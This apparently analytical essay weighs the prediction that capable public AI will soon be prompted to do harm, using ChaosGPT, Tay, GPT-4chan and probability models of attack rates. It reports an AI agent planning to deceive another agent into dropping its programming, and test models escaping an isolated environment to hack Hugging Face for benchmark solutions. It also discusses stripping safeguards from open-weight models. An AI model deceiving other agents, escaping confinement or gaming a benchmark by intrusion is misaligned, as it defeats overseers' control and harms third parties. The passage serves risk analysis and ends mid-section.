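# Whether a Capable Open-Access AI Will Soon Be Prompted to Do Harm

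## The claim, its terms and the ChaosGPT case of 2023

ChaosGPT was an April 2023 experiment in which an anonymous user told an AI program to "destroy humanity" and published a video of the attempt. The program searched the web for weapons, posted on Twitter and did no known harm. Writers on the risks of AI have since cited it to illustrate the prediction that once an AI system anyone can use is capable enough to be dangerous, somebody will soon deliberately ask it to do something dangerous. The prediction depends on a large public including at least one person malicious or reckless enough to make the request, and does not require the system to have hostile aims of its own. Whether the request would lead to serious harm is a separate question.

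### The experiment

A chatbot such as ChatGPT usually answers one message and then waits for the next. Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published on 30 March 2023, keeps working without waiting for a new message. The user gives the program a name, a role and a few goals. Auto-GPT sends these to a language model, which returns a plan. The program then carries out a step with tools such as a web browser, sends the result to the model and requests the next step, repeating this cycle. Software that lets a model pursue a goal over many steps in this way is called an *agent framework*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described the user as supplying only a high-level goal, and the model as creating and executing the plan.

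Auto-GPT is also open-source, so anyone may download its code and change it. On 5 April, six days after its release, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of a modified version at work. The date comes from *Choasgpt* (the site's spelling), an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes.

Before starting the program, the user gave it a character and five goals. The character, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To "Destroy Humanity"* (2023) lists the goals from the video: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, sow chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. Each came with a line of explanation; the one on chaos has the AI taking pleasure in destruction "for its own amusement or experimentation".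 The user also switched on Auto-GPT's continuous mode, in which the program runs without stopping for approval. The user confirmed this choice despite a warning, shown in the video, that the mode is potentially dangerous and that the AI may "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

The most detailed account of what followed is Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*. The model first wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans and plan how to use them. It searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and learned from a news article that the largest nuclear device ever detonated was the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, tested in 1961. It then proposed to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Later it started a second AI agent and assigned it more research on deadly weapons. The second agent declined,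 replying that its focus was on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive this agent into disregarding its programming, but the plan failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

According to The Decoder, the model wrote that it could not get a weapon like the Tsar Bomba without more power. It planned to gain that power by manipulating people, but within the law, which is odd given its brief. It therefore turned to Twitter, where the account posted two tweets fifteen minutes apart on 5 April. One asked what would happen if the account's owner got hold of a Tsar Bomba. The other called human beings destructive and selfish and promised to eliminate them. The account had 19 followers when Vice wrote its report.

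ChaosGPT did little after that. The video runs to roughly 25 minutes, as Futurism noted, and ends without any further result. On 9 April the account was still replying to other users, promising some of them rewards under its future rule. ChaosGPT could in principle have done more, since The Decoder lists its tools as web browsing, reading and saving files, talking to other agents, and executing code. Neither The Decoder nor Vice reports that it executed any code. According to Know Your Meme, the second tweet passed 100,000 views and the video had more than 119,000 within a week.

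### Which part of it was open

Auto-GPT contained no model of its own. It sent each request over the internet to a model at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its user needed a paid account there. Accounts differ on which model answered. The Decoder reports that it was GPT-3.5, reached through OpenAI's official API, which lets outside software send requests to the company's models. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how AI might cause disasters, places the experiment one month after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's newer model, and implies that the experiment used GPT-4. Auto-GPT's makers did advertise their program as "driven by GPT-4", a phrase IFLScience repeated. The Decoder's statement is more specific, and nothing in the rest of the record contradicts it. In either case, the model ran only on OpenAI's servers.

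People use the word "open" for quite different kinds of AI access, and the differences affect what the case can show. A trained language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes these numbers, the model is *open-weight*, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately and alter it. A *hosted* model runs on a provider's servers, and users send it requests and receive answers. The provider can log requests, refuse some of them and ban the people who send them. The two categories overlap, since companies also host open-weight models for customers who have no hardware. *Open-access AI* is the broadest term and covers any system that members of the public can use, whether they download it or reach it through a public service.

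The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observes that once a model's weights are openly released, there is no practical way to erase it from the market, even if it turns out to have capabilities that help malicious users. Hosted models pose a different problem because they can reach many people quickly. The same report gives the example of ChatGPT, which had over 100 million users within two months of its launch.

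Vice presented ChaosGPT as a look at the current state of open-source AI, but only the framework was open. OpenAI could see every request the program made and could have closed the account, although neither Vice nor The Decoder mentions the company doing either. If the user had run an open-weight model at home, no company would have had that power. ChaosGPT is therefore a case of misuse of an open-access system, but a poor guide to what happens with open weights.

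The case also provides limited evidence about *safeguards*, the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* states that the project bypassed the AI's safety filters. The press accounts describe no method beyond assigning the model a character and goals. In a single session, the main model went along with these instructions while the helper agent refused its share of the work, and the operation continued without that helper.

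### The claim, taken apart

"Somebody will soon ask it to do harm" sounds like one assertion. It contains at least five, and a person might accept some of them and reject others:

1. Many people have access to the system.
2. At least one of them wants to cause harm, or is willing to ask for it.
3. Asking is cheap.
4. The system complies, or somebody can make it comply.
5. All of this happens soon after the system becomes available.

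The figures for ChatGPT leave little doubt about access. Motive is more complicated. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* lists people who might release a dangerous AI: the roughly 3 percent of the population whom it describes as sociopaths and psychopaths, workers ruined by automation who want revenge, and seemingly stable people who one day commit a massacre. The 3 percent figure is not an estimate of how many people want to destroy anything. The list also includes people who intend no harm, such as those who think that AI should have the rights of persons or that machines are humanity's proper successors. Someone who released an autonomous system out of such a conviction might do great damage, but that would not be *misuse prompting*, which for this prediction means deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm or to help cause it.

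AI's biggest effect has been to make asking for harm easier. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, contrasts AI with nuclear technology, where the materials are hard to get and very few people may operate the weapons. A person can instruct a system like ChatGPT in ordinary language, without knowing how to program. Agent frameworks further reduce the skill needed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on how governments and companies might keep track of such systems, points out that when a human no longer has to guide each action, the result depends less on that human's expertise. ChaosGPT's user gave it some goals, and the model came up with methods that were feeble but required the user to know nothing about weapons.

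The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* judged in 2024 that users could get around the safeguards of general-purpose systems "with relative ease". That judgement applies to the models of the time, and developers have worked on the problem since. In its weakest form, the prediction is only that somebody will ask an AI to do harm, so even a refused request counts in its favour. The stronger and more interesting version is that the system will start carrying out the request.

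One possible measure of "soon" is the *release lag*, the time from a model's public release to the first documented case of someone prompting it for misuse. The six days between Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT measure how quickly somebody used a new capability, acting over many steps without supervision, for a declared bad purpose. They are not quite a release lag, because they run from the release of the framework, and the model was already in public use. Any such figure is an upper limit, because someone may have tried the same thing earlier, for example on 31 March, and told no one.

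None of the five parts includes the further claim that the attempt succeeds. Bengio keeps the two apart in a poll that he proposes for experts, built on four statements. Statement A is that within ten years it will be known how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. B is that, given A, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such a system to achieve something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded. C is that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself. D is that, even if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us. All four assume that regulation does not change. Writing P for the probability of each statement, he puts the risk of catastrophe at approximately

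P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The expression in brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C comes true, assuming for simplicity that they are independent. Statement B is close to the prediction examined here, but it covers only superhuman systems and sets no deadline for the instruction.

As an invented example, let P(A) be 0.5, P(B) 0.9, P(C) 0.5 and P(D) 0.9. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.1, or just under 5 percent. If new evidence made it certain that someone will give the instruction, P(B) would rise to 1, but the result would rise only to 5 percent. If confidence in the defences instead fell from 0.9 to 0.5, with P(B) still at 0.9, the result would be nearly 24 percent. Anyone who already thinks a malicious request very likely will therefore learn little about the danger from another example of one, and much more from evidence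 about capability and defence. A person may also think catastrophe improbable entirely because of D, without disputing B.

### Three grades of misuse prompting

Requests to do harm differ so much in seriousness that counting them together would be misleading, so it helps to sort them into three grades. A *demonstration* is a stunt or test in which somebody gives the harmful instruction to see or show what happens. *Ordinary crime* harms real people on a limited scale, and includes the voice-cloning scams that *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions as an existing misuse of AI. *Mass harm* is an attempt to kill or disable people on a very large scale, such as by releasing an engineered pathogen, the leading example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

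The grades matter because different people are behind each one. A fraudster wants money and would gain nothing from the end of the world, while a person making a video wants viewers. Evidence that demonstrations follow every release within days is therefore not evidence that attempts at mass harm will. Likewise, the absence of any known attempt at mass harm does not mean that nobody is asking for help with fraud.

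ChaosGPT shows that a request cannot be graded by its wording alone. Taken literally, its first goal is the most extreme request for mass harm that anyone could make, but the project was a demonstration, with a YouTube channel, a title and a link to a Twitter account. Most people who type monstrous things into a computer do not mean them, so it is sensible to grade a request by what the person was evidently trying to bring about, though this can be uncertain when the user is anonymous.

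### How good the evidence is

ChaosGPT is decent evidence for two parts of the claim. The first is that a harmful prompt will come soon, subject to the earlier qualification about what the six days measure. The Center for AI Safety calls ChaosGPT one of the first uses of Auto-GPT. The second is that someone will be willing to give such a prompt. Before April 2023, a sceptic might have doubted that anyone would explicitly instruct an AI to destroy humanity. In Bengio's FAQ, an imaginary sceptic asks why anyone in their right mind would do so, and Bengio answers by citing the malevolence and irrationality in human history, and then ChaosGPT.

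The obvious objection is that ChaosGPT was a joke, though no one has established what its user intended. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says it was "perhaps intended as a joke", and Bengio himself says that it made its point "as a joke for now". The Decoder let readers decide whether the experiment was macabre or entertaining. Somebody posted the video on Auto-GPT's Discord server with the comment "This is not funny", and Vice's reporter disagreed. The villain's dialogue and the effort at publicity suggest an entertainer, and a person with a serious plan to kill everyone would presumably not announce it first.

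Inquirer Technology instead criticized news outlets that had treated ChaosGPT as proof of AI's destructive nature. It argued that the program had no motives and was merely following its user's command. This is correct, but it doesn't weaken the prediction, because the motive in that prediction is the user's.

ChaosGPT did no harm and, according to the available accounts, could not have done the kind of harm it was prompted to do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it "merely a warning" and says it lacked the ability to formulate long-term plans successfully, hack computers, and survive and spread. The Center for AI Safety wrote that it had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, and that agents of its generation struggled with long-term planning and repeated their mistakes.

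Those who take the case seriously reply that a harmless system's failure cannot show what a capable one would do. Bengio grants that AI at the time could not wreak havoc, but asks what it might do in five or ten years. The Center for AI Safety infers that if a system were capable of severe harm, one person prompting it as ChaosGPT was prompted would be enough. This seems right as a reply to the argument that nothing will happen because nothing has. ChaosGPT failed for lack of ability, and AI systems have been growing more capable.

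But supporters of this reply less often mention what else follows from it. If a harmless system is no evidence of what a dangerous one would do, it may also be weak evidence of what people would ask a dangerous one to do. The user of ChaosGPT could treat the destruction of humanity as material for a video because there was no prospect of it. Plenty of people will point a toy gun at a friend but would never point a loaded one. As systems become visibly dangerous, the jokers may drop out and leave only the people who mean it, who are presumably far fewer.

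How reassuring this is depends on whether people who give such instructions as a joke can tell when a system is capable of carrying them out. There is some reason to doubt that they can. Capability increases gradually and without announcement, and ChaosGPT's user went ahead after a warning that the program might take unauthorised actions. The model also receives only text, so a capable and compliant system would take the same steps whether the same instruction was a joke or serious. The joke objection therefore weakens ChaosGPT as evidence about malice, but not as evidence that somebody will type such an instruction. If the system is sufficiently capable, typing it might be enough to cause harm.

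A single case, well known because it was outrageous, can at most raise the probability that someone will make such a request of future systems. Estimating the rate of such requests would require knowing how many people used Auto-GPT in its first week and how many of them privately asked it for something vicious.

### Two earlier stunts

ChaosGPT had a precedent in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter and other services in March 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was posting praise of Hitler and abuse of feminists. Some users had found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but it had to take the bot offline. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, it blamed "a coordinated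 effort by some users" within the first 24 hours. Microsoft could withdraw Tay because the bot was a hosted system.

The second stunt involved a model that was harder to withdraw, because people had downloaded copies before access was cut off. On 3 June 2022, as The Gradient recounts, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a video about a model he had named GPT-4chan, after the anonymous message board 4chan. He had taken GPT-J, an open-source language model, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from the board, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. He then had the model post on 4chan. By his own count, which The Next Web relayed through one of his critics, it posted over 30,000 comments. He also put the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Fortune (2022) reported that people downloaded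 it more than 1,000 times before the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, cut off access.

Kilcher had trained the model to be offensive, which goes beyond prompting, so the case resembles misuse prompting but is not a clear example of it. It is useful mainly for the argument that followed. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning what he had done. Kilcher repeatedly asked his critics for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm from GPT-4chan. The closest answer in The Next Web's report came from Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, who said it was "not impossible" that the bot had pushed somebody over the edge in their worldview. That is a weak answer, but the harm from hateful posts is spread thinly over many readers, so it would be hard to produce an instance even if the harm were considerable. ChaosGPT's two tweets to 19 followers were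 easy to assess by comparison.

Tay and GPT-4chan bring the total to three episodes in seven years, all of them demonstrations in spirit, though not always in effect. The Tay episode supports the "soon" in the prediction as strongly as the ChaosGPT episode does. However, the list is biased toward systems whose misuse made news. A list of public AI releases chosen without regard to scandal would presumably include many that nobody abused, or that somebody abused without attracting attention.

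### Danger that nobody requested

An AI system can act dangerously without a malicious request. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes exogenous harmful behaviour, which is due initially to the user, from endogenous harmful behaviour, which arises mainly from effects within the system. It gives ChaosGPT as an example of exogenous behaviour and Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that called users enemies, as an example of endogenous behaviour.

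A far more serious endogenous case occurred in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and another model on a benchmark of hacking ability. The company had switched off the models' safeguards and confined them to an isolated environment. Over about four days, the models broke out and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which had also hosted GPT-4chan. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose post-mortem Help Net Security summarises, concluded that they were looking for solutions to the benchmark. They obtained parts of three datasets of solutions, but to a different benchmark. People at OpenAI had set the hacking test, but no one had asked the models to attack Hugging Face or directed how they did it.

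This incident does not fulfil the prediction, because no malicious user was involved. It is still relevant to ChaosGPT because *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* listed hacking computers among the abilities ChaosGPT lacked in 2023. Three years later, models under test had that ability to a considerable degree, at least with their safeguards off. The incident does not show whether members of the public can get the same work out of the versions available to them.

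The two kinds of danger need different remedies. When a user makes a malicious request, a provider can refuse it or ban the user, and the authorities can try to find the person responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls for measures to identify users for this purpose. In the OpenAI case, no user had made a malicious request, so the remedy lies in how companies confine their own tests. The two kinds of danger are not always easy to separate. ChaosGPT's user asked for world domination by manipulation but never mentioned deceiving a second AI agent. The model came up with that step itself, in keeping with the character it had been given. If an instruction is vague enough and the agent capable enough, the model might devise much of the harm itself, even though a person asked for harm in the first place.

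## The argument from numbers: one willing person is enough

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety concluded from ChaosGPT that "it only takes one person" to ask a dangerous AI to do harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the same point about any powerful technology that many people can use, and adds that a reckless person can be as dangerous as a malicious one. The argument doesn't depend on ChaosGPT, because even an extremely rare trait becomes more likely to appear in a group as the group grows.

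The strength of this argument depends on how rare the trait is, how large the group is and how long a period is considered. Several writers studied these questions before ChatGPT existed, mostly in relation to bombs and germs.

### The unilateralist's curse

The newsletter calls its lesson an example of the *unilateralist's curse*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses that phrase for a somewhat different situation, in which several people who all want what is best for everybody can each take an action that would affect everybody. Each acts if she judges that the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most of them may see this and hold back, but it goes ahead if even one of them misjudges it. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from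 England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The mathematics is simple. Each of N people estimates the value of the action with some random error, independent of everybody else's. If p is the probability that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one of them does so is

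1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of an action is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone wrongly acts about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is about 97 percent, even though each person is as careful as before.

This formula also applies to malice, because the algebra does not depend on why a person acts. The rest of the theory fits malice badly, because somebody who asks an AI to kill people has not overestimated how much good this would do. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people deciding whether to act alone share their evidence, or imagine a vote among everyone who could take the action and defer to the result. This is sensible advice for a conscientious scientist, but it would not stop a would-be murderer, who already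 knows that nearly everybody disagrees with him.

The curse fits AI better at an earlier stage, when developers decide whether to publish a model. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a hypothetical case in which several research teams could each release an AI system with biological abilities, which would speed up research but might also help someone make a weapon. If only one team thinks the benefits outweigh the risks, its decision settles the matter for all of them. Having more developers therefore makes it more likely that a well-meaning one will misjudge a release. Once the model is out, the chance that someone wants to use it for harm also rises with the number of users.

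Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action has often seemed to turn out well. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his peers would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes this concession. The reply may be right about whistleblowers, and it might even support releasing models openly, but it gives no reason to worry less about people who want to cause harm.

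### The apocalyptic residual

Nick Bostrom, one of the three philosophers behind the 2016 paper, later dealt directly with malice in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He expects that people would then destroy many cities, some out of hatred or for revenge, others for extortion or because of a delusion, and a few just to see what would happen. He uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them.

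According to Bostrom, the destruction of the cities "almost follows from the law of large numbers". That law implies that in a large group, the share of people with some trait will be close to the probability that a randomly chosen person has it. If one person in a million would blow up a city, a country of 50 million would have about 50 such people. But if the probability were one in a trillion, the country would probably have none. The conclusion depends on Bostrom's other premise, that any randomly selected person has a "small but appreciable chance" of wanting to do this. He supports this premise by pointing to the diversity of human character and circumstance. The premise is plausible, given how many kinds of murder people have already committed, but this diversity does not establish how large the chance is.

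Bostrom also explains how the ease of an attack trades off against its destructiveness. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed. When each attack does limited damage, the technology has to be very easy to use for there to be enough attackers to threaten civilization.

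Yoshua Bengio applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. If a recipe for one became generally accessible, he argues, it would be enough for one or a few "genocidal humans" to follow it. He says the damage such people do is currently limited because the states of mind that lead to this kind of violence are somewhat rare and because individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe would remove only the second limit, so his argument relies on the population being large enough to include someone willing to use it.

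The economist Robin Hanson responded to Bostrom's idea before Bostrom's paper reached print. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making it increasingly easy for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance as the answer. His doubt about whether people will have the means for mass destruction leaves open what they would do if they had them.

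### How long the wait would be

An estimate of the wait requires a rate at which people make attempts, and neither Bostrom nor Bengio offers one. Let N be the number of people able to use a system, and let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the average number of attempts per person per year. Divide the time into many very short intervals. In each interval, the probability that a given person makes an attempt is λ times the interval's length, so the probability that she makes none over t years works out at e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. If people act independently, the probability that none of the N people makes an attempt is this number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Nλt). The probability of at least one attempt by time t is therefore

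1 − e^(−Nλt),

and the mean wait for the first attempt is 1/(Nλ) years.

Assume, for illustration, that λ is 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people can use the system, the mean wait for an attempt is a year, and the chance of one within 30 days is about 8 percent. If 10 million people can use it and λ stays the same, the mean wait is under four days, and the chance of an attempt within 30 days is about 99.97 percent.

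The users don't all have to be alike. The formula depends only on the sum of their individual rates, so a given total produces the same result whether every user is slightly inclined to try something terrible or a few are keen and the rest have no inclination.

A single known wait is weak evidence of how often people try to prompt an AI to do harm. ChaosGPT appeared six days after Auto-GPT. A six-day wait is most likely if people make about 61 attempts a year in total, but it would not be very surprising at 10 or 150 a year. Calculating a rate per person would also require knowing how many people used Auto-GPT.

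The physician John Sotos had already published nearly the same model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), to help explain why nobody has detected signals from other planets. He suggested that civilizations might tend to destroy themselves soon after they develop biotechnology. In his model, E people or groups control a means of ending civilization, and each has a probability P of using it in a given year. The probability that the civilization survives for y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), which for small P is almost the same as the exponential formula. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

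To estimate E for Earth, Sotos searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 people were named as authors on at least five. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague capable of ending civilization, which gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. If the work were so expensive that only 2,755 entities could do it, the median would be 251 years. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost, and the one-in-a-million rate behind both figures is a guess.

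In his model, Sotos counts only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it, and he assumes that the weapon never fails. For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though designs for the bomb are comparatively well known. The N in the worked cases above instead includes everyone who can type a request, so the formula gives the wait for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

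### How the answer changes with the harm

A rate of 1 in 100,000 may be far too low for demonstrations, which take almost no effort and can bring attention. For ordinary crime, providers' records of user requests can at least narrow the range of possible rates. For mass harm, λ must be far lower and is almost unknown. The table applies the formula to 10 million users at three assumed rates.

| Assumed attempts per person per year | Mean wait | Chance within 30 days | Chance within a year | Chance within ten years |
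|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 days | 99.97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 year | 8% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 years | 0.08% | 1% | 10% |

If λ for mass harm is 1 in 10 million, we should expect an attempt fairly soon after 10 million people get a system that seems capable enough, but if it is 1 in a billion, we should not expect one in our lifetimes. Most of us will never meet a person as rare as either figure implies, so intuition doesn't help us choose between them. "It only takes one person" is true at both rates, so it doesn't by itself show that an attempt will come soon.

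It would also be a mistake to treat an average rate as if it were known. If the two lower rates in the table are equally likely, the chance of an attempt within a year is about 32 percent, halfway between 63 and 1. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula gives about 40 percent, which is too high because the higher rate can produce more than one attempt in the same year, and the extra attempts raise the average without making a first attempt any more likely.

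The lack of any known attempt so far can tell us something about λ. If 10 million people used a system for a year and none tried to commit mass murder with it, λ would probably be below 3 in 10 million, since a higher rate would leave less than a 5 percent chance of no attempts that year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an essay on open-weight models, therefore goes a little too far, taken literally, when it says that the absence of observed widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". But the inference works only if observers would have noticed an attempt and if people who wanted mass harm thought the system could help them. An attempt that fails in somebody's kitchen may never become known, and a person with a serious plan had little reason to bring it to the chatbots of 2023.

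### Imitation, punishment and cost

The formula assumes that people act independently, but people imitate each other, including when they kill. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes that serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, and that no change in technology explains the shift. The killers were copying one another, in what he calls "a grotesque sort of fad". Bostrom similarly expects that after one attack with an easily made nuclear bomb, everybody would be thinking about the possibility.

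Imitation makes attempts cluster, which lengthens the expected wait for the first one at a given average rate. If attempts average one a year but come in bursts of ten, a burst happens once a decade on average, so the mean wait for the first attempt is ten years instead of one. A long quiet period would then be normal, and it would not indicate how bad the following year might be.

Deterrence lowers λ, but less so for models that people run at home. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor or moderate these models. The police can still arrest a person who acts on a model's answer. But even strong deterrence makes little difference when attempts are frequent. With 10 million users and a rate of 1 in 100,000, preventing nine attempts out of ten would raise the mean wait from under four days to about 36, and the chance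 of an attempt within 30 days would still be 56 percent.

Where attempts are rare, the same reduction matters much more, because it could lengthen the mean wait from ten years to a hundred. But deterrence is likely to be weakest against attempts at mass harm, since the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are by definition willing to accept severe consequences for themselves.

Hardware affects N. Running and altering the largest open-weight models takes money and expertise, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk of misusing them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. If only 10,000 people could run a model, an annual rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce one attempt every ten years on average. That protection mostly disappears once a company hosts the model for anyone with a credit card, though the company can then monitor its customers' use.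 *Beyond the Binary* also notes that a model's size is an imperfect measure of what it can do, so a dangerous model may turn out to run on fairly cheap machines.

N also shrinks if the system refuses harmful requests and few people can get past the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards on an open-weight model, but it remains concerned about highly motivated malicious actors. The argument from numbers applies again here, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards for people who lack the skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that once a skilled person has altered a model and shared the result, many other people can have it too.

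### Whether those who want to can

So far, the numbers concern attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success by time t is

1 − e^(−Nλst).

Suppose people attempt mass harm once a year on average. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the average wait for a success is a thousand years, but if one in ten succeeds, it is ten years. The prediction that someone will soon make an attempt would come true in both cases, but only the higher success rate would put the world in serious danger.

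One reason to think s has been very small until now is that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, as Amodei suggests. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot make a virus. Amodei's exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks. He thinks these cases became famous partly because such people are so unusual.

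One difficulty for this theory is that many terrorists are relatively well educated. Amodei replies that if a successful attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will almost by definition have it, even if most who would like to attack do not. This is logically sound, but it means we can learn little from successful attacks about whether ability and the desire to attack are correlated. Better support for the theory is that crimes needing little skill, such as school shootings, are much more common than attacks with germs or nerve gas.

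The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good test case because it had the motive and some of the skill. On 20 March 1995, five of its members boarded separate trains on the Tokyo subway and left bags of liquid sarin, a nerve agent, which vaporized. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* reports 13 dead and 5,800 injured, while Amodei gives 14 dead. According to the *Overview*, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world. Bostrom writes that it had also sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

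Seiichi Endo, who had studied virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola for the cult Aum Shinrikyo but failed. Amodei says that even Endo, whom he mistakenly calls Aum's leader (the leader was Shoko Asahara), lacked enough expertise and resources to succeed. The case shows that people who want mass death sometimes have scientific training. It also suggests that such training was not enough in 1995, even with an organization behind it. Aum's sarin attack killed many people in the subway, but sarin does not spread from person to person as a contagious disease does.

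Aum shows that λ, the rate of serious attempts at mass harm, is above zero, but not how far above. Aum is well known because it got so far, and groups that wanted the same thing but gave up early would have left little trace.

Amodei worries that AI will give would-be attackers the skill they lack. He imagines a model guiding a person of average ability through a complicated process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps somebody fix a computer. A loner would then have the abilities of a virologist without the career and temperament that usually come with them. In early 2026, Amodei believed that models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

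Such help might have been enough if Endo mainly lacked expertise, but advice alone would have helped less if the main problem was resources, since a model that produces text does not provide a laboratory or people experienced in working in one. Amodei mentions both shortages and does not say which mattered more. An organized group may gain more from AI than a loner does, because it can supply money, space and several people for the work that the model cannot do.

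AI could greatly increase the number of people able to create new pathogens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites an estimate that 30,000 people now have the talent, training and access to technology to do so, and treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of such people. If one in a million of them tried to cause a pandemic each year, there would be one attempt every 33 years on average. If AI made another 3 million people equally capable, and they made attempts at the same rate, there would be about three a year. But if Amodei is right about motive and skill, the newcomers would be more inclined to attack than the experts are, so this calculation would understate the danger.

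Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people able to carry out a biological attack may not choose to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It might also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience even with an AI guiding them. This objection is stronger than the claim that such people lack skill, because a better model would not obviously remove it. An agent that did most of the work would reduce the need for patience, but it would not make the attack more attractive to somebody who wants to be seen holding a gun.

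Amodei thinks it would be unwise to rely on this. The 9/11 hijackers were willing to spend a great deal of time and effort, and a motive that is extremely rare "only has to materialize once". He would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years.

These two opinions are consistent, and the formula shows how small a rate they require. An invented example of a serious risk is a one-in-five chance of a major attack within four years when 10 million people have access. This corresponds to one attack a year for every 180 million people with access. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the chance over four years would be about 2 percent, and surveys and crime records probably couldn't distinguish the two rates in advance.

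## How quickly copies without safeguards appear

One skilled person can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model and publish the resulting *safety-stripped copy* for everyone else. Anyone who can run it then has a system that complies with harmful requests, as the prediction requires.

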